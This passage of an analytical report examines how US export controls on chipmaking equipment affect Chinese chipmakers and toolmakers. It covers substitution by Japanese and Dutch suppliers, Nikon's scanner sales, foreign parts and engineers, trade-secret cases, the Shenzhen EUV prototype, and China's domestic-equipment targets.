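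South Korea, Israel and Germany had adopted no comparable controls by late 2024. Reinsch and colleagues expected Washington to exempt South Korea from its next extraterritorial rule, but the rule issued in December 2024 did not. It covers machines made in South Korea, Israel and Malaysia, including those made there by Japanese and Dutch subsidiaries, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. It exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A Korean maker of etching machines may therefore face tighter limits than Tokyo Electron, even though South Korea imposed fewer controls than Japan.

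The United States can control foreign-made machines under two sets of rules. Its foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with American technology. Its de minimis rules cover foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value, usually 10 or 25 percent, though for certain lithography machines any controlled American part is enough. A toolmaker can sometimes avoid both sets of rules by removing American technology from its products. One industry source told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising it to Chinese buyers.

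American companies have also replaced some exports from the United States with equipment from their own factories abroad. CSIS calculated in its *True Impact* study that the three largest sold China 1.6 times as much equipment as the United States exported there in 2021, and 3.1 times as much in 2024. The difference came from foreign factories such as Lam Research's large site in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to shipments from the United States. The December 2024 rule limited this workaround.

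### Evidence that Chinese buyers switched

Some Chinese chipmakers wanted to switch before they had to. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people on the work full time. In April 2024 one of its investors told the Financial Times that YMTC preferred Chinese equipment if it was usable, then equipment from countries other than the United States, and failing that a new machine developed with a supplier.

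Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had quickly lost business in China to third-country suppliers after the October 2022 rules. Toolmakers know which bids they lost, but these companies stood to gain from looser rules, and two of them, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, also paid for the study. A more independent New York Federal Reserve study from April 2024, which Reinsch and colleagues cite, found that non-American suppliers of Chinese companies earned higher revenues and profits after the United States listed those companies, while the revenue of affected American suppliers fell by 8.6 percent.

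The trade figures are weaker evidence that Chinese buyers switched suppliers. Japan exported $3.32 billion of chipmaking equipment and related tools to China in the first quarter of 2024, 82 percent more than a year earlier. But China also provided 45 percent of major Western toolmakers' revenue that quarter, nearly double its share a year before, and American toolmakers' sales in China were growing quickly. Japanese exports would have risen steeply in such a boom even if no buyer had switched.

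Better evidence comes from sales figures that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from the toolmakers. Between 2022 and 2024, American toolmakers' sales to companies already on a US restricted list fell by about $1 billion, or 56 percent, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to such companies more than tripled, to $4.2 billion.

Only part of that increase can be substitution. ASML accounts for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total, and no American company sells scanners, so most of its sales did not replace American ones. That leaves Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion, which is the most it can have taken from American rivals and is close to what they lost. The list of restricted companies also grew. After YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, every machine it bought from Tokyo Electron counted as a sale to a restricted company, even if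 YMTC had bought the same kinds of machines before.

American toolmakers also made up for much of the loss by selling to other customers in China, where it was often easier to find another buyer for an American machine than another seller. Lam Research's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to the wider group of companies that were on a list by February 2025, many of which could still buy freely in 2024, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that some of the new customers were standing in for the old ones. In 2024 two of the American toolmakers earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from this wider group, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 percent.

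The United States listed many of those stand-in buyers in December 2024. In early 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were slightly below their 2024 level, so the listings do not appear to have sent more business to the Netherlands and Japan as expected, although a few months of data are too little to be sure. In 2026 the Chinese outlet 芯智讯 reported that Japan's large toolmakers were stalling in China while the localisation rate had doubled in four years. China's share of ASML's sales also fell. It was a third of total sales in 2025, and TrendForce reports that it was 14 percent of system sales in the second quarter of 2026.

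Japanese sales could have fallen because chipmakers with full warehouses buy less from everyone, so the drop does not prove that substitution failed. But it fits the view of Reinsch and colleagues that Chinese toolmakers gain more than third-country ones when American firms lose business. Chinese companies won 47 percent of the equipment tenders that Chinese chipmakers held between January and August 2023. For etching and cleaning machines at older nodes, the next-best supplier may now be Naura or AMEC.

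The evidence therefore points to a real but limited move to second-tier suppliers, mostly by companies that could no longer buy American tools. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* was similarly cautious, calling the question of whether other countries would design out American machines "more of a mystery" than the controls' effect on revenue.

### Could Nikon replace ASML?

Chinese chipmakers can still buy immersion lithography scanners from ASML, so they have not yet needed a second-tier supplier. When the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's newer models in 2023, they turned to its older NXT:1980i. Their orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and China's share of the immersion scanners that ASML sold rose from 45 to 70 percent, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. If ASML were barred from selling the older model too, Chinese chipmakers would have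 to turn to Nikon.

Nikon has been looking for Chinese customers. In 2024 Tokunari, its chief operating officer and chief financial officer, spoke of a "remarkable number of inquiries" about upgraded versions of its older machines, according to BTW Media's *Nikon fields remarkable demand for older chip tools in China*. He also said that Nikon was making a strong marketing push in China with new 193 nm scanners that complied with export controls, as Taipei Times (2024) reported. Worldwide sales, including refurbished machines, show little sign that the push worked. These are the figures from Nikon (2026):

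| Year to March | Immersion scanners | Dry 193 nm scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 8 |
| 2024 | 11 | 8 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 |
| 2026 | 0 | 3 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 | 7 |

Nikon had 1.3 percent of the immersion market in 2024. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a rougher figure of 90 percent for ASML, which would fit a good year for Nikon, such as the year to March 2024. Nikon had planned to sell three immersion scanners in the year to March 2026, but in November 2025 it said in its *Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter* (2025) that these sales had slipped to the following year. The forecast for the year to March 2027 is also three, so it may include no new business.

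Nikon is more hopeful. Its *Q&A of Financial Results for the Year Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports that several major chipmakers have made specific inquiries, mainly about the NSR-S636E, an immersion scanner for the most critical layers. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, says orders are close and that Nikon can charge less than ASML because it makes many parts itself. The inquiries may not come from China. Chipmakers elsewhere also want a second supplier, and they would compete with Chinese buyers for the few machines Nikon builds.

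Nikon makes far too few immersion scanners to supply China's whole industry, but it might be able to equip a single 7 nm factory. If ASML sold about as many immersion scanners in 2024 as in 2025, China bought roughly 90 of them that year, eight times what Nikon sold worldwide in its best recent year. By the earlier estimate, a 7 nm factory could make 50,000 wafers a month with 15 of ASML's scanners. If Nikon's scanners were as fast, Nikon could deliver 15 in 16 months at its best recent rate, or in five years at the rate it forecasts.

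Putting the scanners into a running factory would be harder than buying them. An ASML machine will usually have printed the layers below, and overlay is worse when layers are printed by different makes of scanner. Two machines of the same make distort the pattern similarly, so much of the error cancels out, but with two makes it may not. Suppose the normal overlay error is 1.5 nm and the mismatch between two makes introduces another error of 2 nm. If the two errors are independent, they combine to 2.5 nm (the square root of 1.5² + 2²). In the earlier example of 20 nm gaps, neighbouring gaps would then measure 17.5 and 22.5 nm.

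Van Gerven says it is hard to align with layers printed by ASML's machines, even for a cheaper scanner that otherwise matches ASML's. Nikon is developing an immersion platform that it says will be compatible with ASML's machines, and it aims to deliver a prototype to a major chipmaker by 2027. Qualification would then take months or years, so the platform is unlikely to help a Chinese factory much before the end of the decade.

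A factory could avoid much of the matching problem by using Nikon's current machines on a new line, for all the layers that must align most closely. Or it could use them for the coarse layers, where a misalignment of a few nanometres does no harm, and move its ASML scanners to the fine ones. Even dry scanners would be useful for the coarse layers. SemiAnalysis argues that dry 193 nm scanners could also print the lines of a 7 nm chip with quadruple patterning, at a k₁ of 0.385. However, if the practical limits for dry and immersion scanners differ by the same ratio as the theoretical limits, cuts in those lines closer together than about 117 nm would need separate masks. At a 40 nm pitch, that means at least three masks where immersion needs two, and each mask is another chance to misalign the pattern.

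Servicing is also difficult, because only the maker's engineers and spare parts can keep a scanner running reliably. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. Nikon would have to support a fleet many times larger than its recent sales. Over two years it spent about ¥2 billion on "optimization of service bases", which it books as a restructuring cost. Its precision equipment business also made an operating loss in the year to March 2026. The loss gives Nikon a reason to want Chinese orders but leaves it less money to prepare for them.

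Nikon would probably need permission from Tokyo as well. SemiAnalysis understood the early 2023 agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to cover immersion scanners, and Japan's licensing list includes lithography machines. If Japan granted the licences, a ban on ASML would mainly leave China with higher spending, lower output and some years of adjustment. If Japan refused them, the next-best supplier would be Aishengna, and chipmakers that needed new scanners for 7 nm would have to wait for a Chinese machine capable of producing it.

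## How foreign parts, companies and engineers help Chinese toolmakers

If Chinese chipmakers could not buy immersion scanners from ASML or Nikon, they would depend on Aishengna, which relies on Japanese parts for its own scanner.

Importing finished machines shortens the chipmakers' lag but does little for the toolmakers, and may hold them back by taking away their customers. CSET lists five things that could help Chinese toolmakers catch up: parts for their machines, government subsidies, explicit knowledge, tacit know-how, and chipmakers willing to test their products. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in drawings, patents or software files. Tacit know-how is skill that engineers cannot fully write down, such as working out why a machine has started printing badly. Subsidies and willing customers have to come mostly from within China, but parts and both kinds of knowledge can come from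 abroad.

### Parts from abroad

Toolmakers build their machines largely from parts that other companies make. In a July 2024 panel discussion, Gerald Yin, chairman of the Shanghai etching-machine maker AMEC, said the company buys most of the thousands of parts in its products from more than 600 suppliers around the world. He warned that if just one supplier pulled out, AMEC might be unable to ship any machines. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published the discussion in translation.

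The lag model for chipmakers therefore also applies to toolmakers, with parts in place of machines. Suppose a new etching machine needs a power supply that Chinese suppliers will take four years to match and a pump that will take them six. The toolmaker can start at once if it can buy both abroad, but it must wait six years if nobody abroad will sell it the pump, even if Chinese power supplies improve sooner.

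Importing parts can save Chinese toolmakers a lot of time. A Chinese scanner maker that can import a laser, for example, does not have to wait for the Chinese laser maker RSLaser to catch up. In Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, the former CIA analyst Alex Rubin compares Chinese toolmakers to the maker of the C919 airliner. China assembles the aircraft and wants it to compete with Boeing and Airbus, but buys parts from American and European suppliers.

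Yin said that about 60 percent of the parts in AMEC's etching machines came from within China, as did about 80 percent of those in its MOCVD (metal-organic chemical vapour deposition) machines, which grow thin crystal layers, mostly for LEDs and similar devices. Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer* concluded from these figures that AMEC was close to basic self-sufficiency. But AMEC can't build a working machine without the remaining parts, which are probably the hardest to make. Yin also didn't say whether his percentages referred to the number of parts or their value. Some of the parts he counted as domestic came from foreign suppliers' branches in China, which face restrictions of their own, so the share from Chinese companies was lower.

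In the same discussion, Yin predicted that China would reach basic self-sufficiency in chipmaking equipment that summer, but said AMEC would need two more years to deal with the remaining parts. Both could be true if Chinese versions of nearly every part existed but many weren't yet good enough to use. The South China Morning Post reported that he acknowledged gaps in quality and reliability. In 2026, an executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker similarly told Nikkei Asia that there are Chinese versions of every foreign part one can think of, though they may not last as long or perform as well.

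Small differences in durability matter because a machine has so many parts. For example, if an etching machine has 50 parts whose failure stops it, and each lasts five years on average, it will stop about ten times a year. If the toolmaker replaces ten of those parts with domestic ones that last one year, the machine will stop about 18 times a year. If each repair takes two days, the machine will be able to work about 90 percent of the year instead of 95. A chipmaker would notice that drop, even though 40 of the 50 parts are as good as before.

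Chinese toolmakers can't import every part they need, because some aren't for sale. Hwatsing, which makes polishing machines, couldn't buy some core parts because its competitors make them only for themselves, according to its general manager, Zhang Guoming. It had to develop its own before it could sell anything. Chen Lu, who runs the inspection company Skyverse, said that no other company in the world offers some of the parts his firm needs. This may be one reason why Chinese toolmakers are weaker in inspection than in etching. Hwatsing's success in polishing shows that a company can overcome a lack of available parts, although CSET considers polishing machines less complex than most chipmaking tools.

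### When American parts are off limits

Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot get American parts, but that there are "many parts that Europe and Japan can backfill."

American companies are rarely the only ones that make a given part. The leading makers of vacuum pumps and valves, for instance, include Edwards of Britain, Ebara of Japan and VAT of Switzerland. A Chinese toolmaker that American companies may not supply can usually still legally buy a Japanese pump, provided the pump is on no control list and has little American content.

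In the etching example, suppose the best pump is American but a Japanese company sells one that is good enough. An American ban would then delay the Chinese toolmaker only for as long as it takes to fit the Japanese pump, not for six years.

That can still take a while. Lv Guangquan, the chairman of the deposition company Piotech, said in the panel discussion that almost every part involves some customisation and that Piotech brings its suppliers in while it is still designing a machine. A pump from another maker may vibrate differently or respond more slowly, so the toolmaker has to adjust the design and test it again, and its customers may want to requalify the machine. Some parts, most clearly the mirrors that Zeiss makes for ASML's EUV scanners, have no good substitute anywhere.

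### Parts in the Chinese immersion scanner

The closest thing to a parts list for the Chinese immersion scanner is Asia Times's description of SMEE's SSA800. Chinese analysts cited in the article say SMEE moved its immersion technology and engineers to Yuliangsheng in 2025, and that the same team now works within Aishengna on essentially the same machine. Media reports say about 70 percent of the SSA800's parts are Chinese. These include the stages that move the wafer, from Beijing U-Precision, and the temperature control system, from Naura. The foreign parts, some of them second-hand, include Zeiss lenses, the laser light source and software for synchronising the machine's movements.

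This list is weak evidence because it also includes a vacuum chamber, which an EUV scanner needs but an immersion scanner has no obvious use for. Somebody may have confused the two machines. Still, the optics and the laser are plausibly the hardest parts to replace, because Chinese suppliers are furthest behind in them. The claim about Japanese parts comes from The Information, which broke the news about the new scanner. Press summaries of its report do not identify the parts.

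The summaries also disagree about what held up production in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* attributes the delays to local suppliers, meaning Chinese ones. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) does too, but it relies on Tom's Hardware, so it isn't independent support. A later Tom's Hardware article mentions the imports from Japan and, in the same sentence, blames delays at "those local suppliers", as if the Japanese companies had been late. The article probably combined two separate facts by mistake, since a Japanese company isn't a local supplier in Shanghai.

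If Chinese suppliers caused the delays, the shift to domestic parts has a drawback that a localisation rate doesn't measure. Aishengna would be safer from export controls if it bought everything in China, but it might build fewer scanners for some years. Losing the Japanese parts as well would give it a second bottleneck.

### Buying a whole company

A toolmaker that buys a foreign competitor gets its designs and patents, the engineers who know how its machines behave, and customers who have already qualified those machines. In 2016 the state-owned investor Beijing E-Town bought Mattson, an American maker of dry stripping machines.

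Based on CSET's figures, China's share of the world market for these machines rose from about 18 percent in 2019 to 35 percent in 2024. Most of the 2019 share probably came from China's purchase of Mattson, because CSET describes the other two Chinese suppliers, Naura and AMEC, as newcomers.

The purchase explains less of the growth after 2019, because Mattson already belonged to E-Town by then. Naura entered the market in 2024 and took 7 percent of it, about $21 million. Mattson and AMEC must have gained most of the other ten points. Mattson became the world's largest supplier, ahead of Kokusai of Japan, while Lam Research and South Korea's PSK each lost almost 13 points. Mattson seems to have done well under Chinese ownership, or at least to have kept its customers.

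It is harder to tell how much China learned from Mattson. CSET counts Mattson's sales as Chinese because the company is Chinese-owned, but it is still based in the United States. If American engineers design a machine and an American factory builds it, its sale raises China's market share without changing what engineers in China can do. Naura's entry is better evidence of Chinese ability, though nothing shows that Naura learned from Mattson. Knowing how to strip resist off a wafer also may not help much with other machines, since it is easier than etching the fins of a transistor. In the far larger market for etching machines, China's gains came from Naura and AMEC.

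An American subsidiary also remains subject to American law. The US government has since added Beijing E-Town to the Entity List, so anyone, presumably including Mattson, needs a licence to send it American goods or technical data.

In the same year, the United States stopped a similar purchase. A Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, had offered to buy Aixtron, the German maker of deposition machines. The German government approved the sale, then withdrew its approval in October 2016 to review it again. The United States could intervene because Aixtron owned a subsidiary in California. In December President Obama prohibited the fund from acquiring that business, and the whole offer collapsed. The US Treasury said the risk came partly from the military uses of Aixtron's overall technical knowledge and experience.

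Blocking the sale denied China Aixtron's engineers and designs, but the Chinese company AMEC still developed its own machines for MOCVD, Aixtron's speciality, in the decade after 2014. Between 2019 and 2024, China rose from fourth to first among suppliers of deposition machines for products other than integrated circuits, a category that probably includes MOCVD. AMEC might have progressed faster with Aixtron's help, or a Chinese-owned Aixtron might have left it less room to grow.

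CSET recommended that the United States and its allies align their screening of such investments. Otherwise a buyer that one government turns away can look for a similar company in another country, much as chipmakers do with machines.

### Hiring engineers

Yin, the founder of AMEC, worked in Silicon Valley from 1984 to 2004 for Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, then returned to China and started the company at 60. Lam and Applied lead the field that AMEC entered. The heads of Piotech and Skyverse also have overseas backgrounds. Yin claims that Chinese people who had studied abroad created 70 to 80 percent of the advanced chipmaking machines developed in the United States, but nobody can check that figure, and he has an interest in flattering his peers.

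In 2021 CSET estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for toolmakers outside China. Few returned, but those who did often got top jobs. This fits the view of CSET's expert panel that know-how matters more to Chinese lithography than any other input. Companies seldom publish what didn't work, so one experienced engineer can save a team years by telling it which approaches have already failed.

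To raise the number of returners, China began an aggressive drive in 2019 to recruit chip experts working abroad, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching ASML's staff since at least 2020. Recently retired Chinese-born engineers are especially attractive to recruiters because they know a great deal and have fewer professional ties to lose.

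The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. It converted 3.42 percent of laser energy into EUV light, whereas a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. With the same laser, Lin's source would produce about 38 percent less light than a commercial one. That is impressive for a team that started recently, but conversion efficiency is only one of several requirements for a light source.

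Hiring has limits. ASML lets only selected employees see its information on EUV, so most engineers who leave know their own part of the machine and little about the rest. A team that hires light source specialists still won't know how to polish the mirrors, because Zeiss does that work and its employees have the knowledge. Recruits also leave. Lv of Piotech complained that small companies with money from investors and local governments poach staff from the leading Chinese toolmakers, copy their products and sell them very cheaply. This spreads knowledge through the industry, but it may leave the leaders with less money to develop their next machines.

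### Training and contract research before October 2022

Foreign toolmakers also taught Chinese engineers through their normal business. Until October 2022, they could do planning, troubleshooting and contract research for advanced Chinese factories. This teaching helped China's chipmakers directly and its toolmakers indirectly.

An engineer at SMIC who has worked beside a Lam Research team for years knows how steadily a good etching machine runs and what the first signs of a fault look like. That engineer can hold an AMEC machine to the same standard, tell AMEC exactly what is wrong with it, or go to work for AMEC. It is hard to say how much knowledge has spread this way, because it doesn't show up in sales or patent records.

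Much of the skill seems to have left with the foreign service teams. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC lost yield in 2025 because of problems with maintaining and validating equipment. Some of its foreign machines also reportedly stood idle for lack of spare parts and field service. Training can't make up for missing parts, but maintenance should have caused fewer problems if SMIC's own staff had learned everything the service teams knew.

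### Trade secrets

Hiring a competitor's former employee is usually legal, but taking the competitor's files is not. Public debate often confuses the two, so this section uses only cases that a court or the company itself has established.

In the largest case, ASML won a judgement of $845 million in 2019 over stolen trade secrets about software that corrects photomasks for distortions in printing. Reuters describes the defendant as a former ASML engineer from China, but the formal defendant was his American company, XTAL. The defendant filed for bankruptcy, and ASML did not get its secrets back. According to court documents cited by Reuters, the defendant continues to operate in Beijing with support from the Chinese government. In early 2023 ASML also disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said it did not think the loss was material to its business.

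Software is the most useful of a toolmaker's secrets to steal, because a copy works as well as the original. A stolen drawing of a mirror is much less useful to someone who cannot polish one.

No court has established that the engineers in China's EUV programme stole anything, and Reuters could not determine whether ASML had taken legal action against any of them. They signed confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce across borders, and European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former employees. An engineer who leaves after twenty years also inevitably takes what he has learned with him, and the law has no clear way to separate that knowledge from ASML's secrets.

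### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A Chinese team drew on foreign parts, engineers and copying to complete a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. Reuters reported this that December, relying mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The government runs the project and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers.

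Former ASML engineers led the work. One received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. In the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues, who were also using aliases, and was told to call them by their false names.

The team salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through the second-hand market, sometimes using chains of intermediary companies to hide the real buyer. It also used Nikon and Canon parts that are subject to export restrictions. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was unaware of such reports. Older machines aren't hard to find. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Chinese auctions were still offering old ASML lithography machines in October 2025.

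Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of EUV and DUV machines. A camera above each desk films the work, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the team probably had no complete one to copy. It relied on parts and on ASML veterans who remembered how such a machine fits together. Reuters' sources said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

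The prototype EUV machine fills almost an entire factory floor. ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus, and after failing to match that size, the team made its own many times larger to get more power. The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips by the time of the report. The main problem is the optics. An institute in Changchun got the machine running by finding a way to feed the light into its optical system, but the optics are still far behind Zeiss's.

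The machine's light source may not be entirely Chinese. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a reverse-engineered prototype built around a light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary. If this is the same machine, generating light is a smaller achievement than it sounds. However, Chinese teams do have light sources of their own, including Lin's and one at the Harbin Institute of Technology that uses a different method and has reached about 100 watts. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so exposing a wafer with the Harbin source would take roughly six times as long.

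### What taking a machine apart can teach

Reverse engineering is good at recovering explicit knowledge. Engineers can take a part to pieces to learn its dimensions, materials and order of assembly. They can also see which of several possible designs ASML chose, and so avoid the ones it rejected.

Examining a part doesn't show engineers how it was made. They can measure a Zeiss mirror as precisely as their instruments allow and still not know how to make one, a process that takes Zeiss months. They also can't tell which dimensions have to be exact and which can be slightly off. Copying everything as exactly as possible wastes effort, but if they guess wrong, the machine drifts out of adjustment for reasons they can't see.

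In October 2025 a writer for The National Interest reported that a Chinese company had taken apart an ASML DUV scanner, failed to reassemble it and asked ASML for help. The story, which Asia Times got second-hand, doesn't name the company or a source, so it may not be true. But the bonuses in Shenzhen for reassembling single parts suggest that reassembly is difficult.

The hardest thing to copy is the ability to keep a machine running all day. The laser in an EUV light source has to hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second, or about 4.3 billion a day. A demonstration succeeds if the laser hits the droplets for a few minutes, but in a factory, a laser that missed one in a million would miss more than 4,000 a day. Every hit also produces a little debris that can settle on the mirrors. If the light bounced off ten mirrors and each became 1 percent less reflective, the wafer would get almost 10 percent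 less light, and the machine would slow down or print badly until someone cleaned the mirrors.

Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work for ASML, told Reuters that he would count it as meaningful progress if the Chinese light source had enough power, ran reliably and didn't cause too much contamination. Reuters' sources confirmed only that it works. Engineers achieve reliability and low contamination largely by running the machine for thousands of hours, finding out what breaks and changing it. ASML's former employees can shorten this process by recognising faults they have seen before, but the Shenzhen machine has different optics and a different layout, so many of its faults will be new to them. ASML was working on its own design and still needed 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype, in 2001, to chips on the market, in 2019.

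Only chipmakers can provide the necessary practice, and for a long time they saw little reason to. Lv recalled that in Piotech's early years, the company had to give chipmakers its machines for free and even pay them to test the equipment, and some still refused. Etching and deposition companies have spent two decades getting past that stage. Aishengna's scanners are only now entering that stage at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which will learn how often the machines stop and what it takes to restart them.

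## What export controls have done so far

Export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to test domestic machines they had long avoided, but the controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and engineers. Analysts disagree about whether Chinese toolmakers would be further along today without the controls.

### Customers gained and help lost

*Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026) argues that the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. It says Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, but the American rules of October 2022 left them little choice. One industry insider called the switch to domestic machines the "largest unforced technology transfer in history". The article concludes that Washington could now slow Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing its controls.

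*Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, a brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies from about 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that toolmakers improve by working closely with the best chipmakers, and that Chinese toolmakers have weak ties to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In a UBS survey it cites, 70 percent of respondents rated Chinese machines worse for stability, precision and reliability, and only 3 percent expected Chinese toolmakers to break through in critical equipment within three years.

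Those three years are now over. The survey was about right on lithography but too pessimistic about etching, where Chinese firms had 11 percent of the world market for dry etching machines by 2024. DIIS also expected China's share of world equipment purchases to fall to 20 percent in 2023, but it was probably about a third, so Chinese toolmakers lost foreign help while their home market was booming.

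Both accounts can be right, because the controls affected toolmakers differently. A company whose machine is almost good enough mainly needs customers. When YMTC lost its American suppliers in 2022, it could turn to AMEC and Naura for etching machines, and both companies learned from the work. Customers with no other supplier are little help to a company that has no usable machine. SMEE had no working immersion scanner to sell in 2022, and ASML was still supplying China, so the controls gave SMEE no new market for immersion scanners. They did limit the American parts it could buy.

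The balance also changed over time. In April 2018 the United States restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, and Chinese leaders took this as a warning. For the next four years, customers were more eager to buy Chinese tools, and the toolmakers could generally still buy American parts and advice. CSIS suggests in its November 2024 study *True Impact* that by 2022 customers could hardly become more eager, so the later controls mostly cut off toolmakers' access to American help. This is less convincing for memory factories, because YMTC had wanted to replace its American machines since 2019 but only had to after 2022.

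### Growth before and after the controls

CSIS calculated that in 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value, and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought. If Chinese toolmakers sold almost nothing abroad, China bought about a third of the world's equipment that year. The research firm Bernstein put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 15 percent.

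CSIS's main argument is that China set out to replace foreign machines long before the United States withheld them. A government roadmap of September 2015 set targets for the industry, and most of the deadlines have passed:

| Target set in 2015 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 90–32 nm equipment from Chinese toolmakers | before 2020 | Probably missed, since their share of all equipment was still 10 to 15 percent in 2023 |
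| Half of 90 nm lithography machines | before 2020 | Missed: even in 2021, Chinese factories weren't using SMEE's 90 nm scanner for mass production |
| 30 percent of 20–14 nm equipment | before 2025 | No reliable figure, but Chinese machines are strong mainly at 28 nm and older nodes |
| Domestic immersion scanners | before 2025 | Missed: SMIC was testing one in 2025, and small-scale production began in 2026 |
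| Domestic EUV scanners | before 2030 | A prototype that had made no working chips by late 2025 |

The Chinese government was funding domestic toolmakers before the main export controls began. The Big Fund bought a stake in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

Research spending follows a similar pattern. CSIS added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast from 2015 onwards, both before and after the controls. The growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. Stockpiling is one possible reason, and another that CSIS suggests is that foreign help had become harder to get. The slowdown could also partly reflect the larger size of the budgets, since an extra billion yuan doubles a budget of one billion but raises a budget of four billion by only a quarter.

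The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which don't publish such figures, and they include Naura's research on equipment for solar panels and batteries.

CSIS concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its aim of replacing foreign machines. As an analogy, it says that if the United States began selling China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. The analogy fits the government, which would buy the submarines itself, better than it fits chipmakers, which have to make chips that customers want at a price they will pay. Chipmakers kept buying foreign machines for years while the government set targets for domestic ones, so the controls may have changed their behaviour much more than the government's aims.

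It is hard to tell how much export controls contributed to YMTC's campaign to avoid American technology. YMTC began the campaign before any significant controls applied to it, so it might have done the same without them. But the campaign also began a year after the restrictions on ZTE, and CSIS attributes it to fear of future controls. A control on one company can therefore change what another company buys.

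These data don't show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls began, which could mean that the controls had no effect or that two large effects cancelled out. For example, losing foreign competitors could have raised their growth by ten percentage points a year while losing foreign parts lowered it by ten.

Comparing industries doesn't show whether export controls slow China down, because the United States mostly controls technologies that are hard to copy. China would have made less progress in those than in other technologies even if controls had sped it up. CSIS points out that China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, while the United States had no controls on that equipment. But CSIS also considers technical complexity the biggest difference between solar and chipmaking equipment. In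 electric cars, Tesla trained Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. The solar and electric car cases do show that foreign help can build up a Chinese industry.

### The half-domestic rule and a crowded market

China's late-2025 rule that chipmakers buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic toolmakers may be less strict than it sounds. Tom's Hardware calls it a mandate, but American Affairs, which gives more detail, calls it unofficial guidance that officials have probably never written down. The journal's industry sources say authorities typically reject proposals below 50 percent but make exceptions when suitable Chinese machines are scarce. The guidance seems to apply mainly to older nodes, and advanced factories have much more leeway.

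The rule would be much harder to meet if officials count equipment by value rather than by number of machines, because the average Chinese machine costs much less than the average foreign one. A factory that spends a quarter of its equipment budget on foreign scanners would have to spend two thirds of the rest on Chinese machines to reach half by value.

The rule is similar to the 2015 target of 50 percent for older nodes, but several years late, so export controls did not create the goal, though they probably made it easier to enforce. A chipmaker that might lose its foreign suppliers has less reason to resist buying domestic machines, which are also better than they were in 2015. American Affairs expects that by 2028 any new factory in China could run with half its machines from domestic toolmakers, even without government support.

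Naura has benefited most visibly. Its revenue was 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, full-year revenue would be about six times the 2020 figure. Ma (2026), in *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap*, reports that the world's top 20 toolmakers included one Chinese company in 2022 and three in 2025, with Naura fifth, AMEC 13th and SMEE 20th.

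Naura's exact rank is less certain than its growth. The Japanese research firm Global Net compiled the ranking partly from estimates because Naura had not yet published its results. Securities analysts expected Naura's 2025 revenue to be 46.8 billion to 52 billion yuan. To reach even the lower figure, Naura would have needed more than twice as much revenue in the last quarter as it averaged in the earlier quarters.

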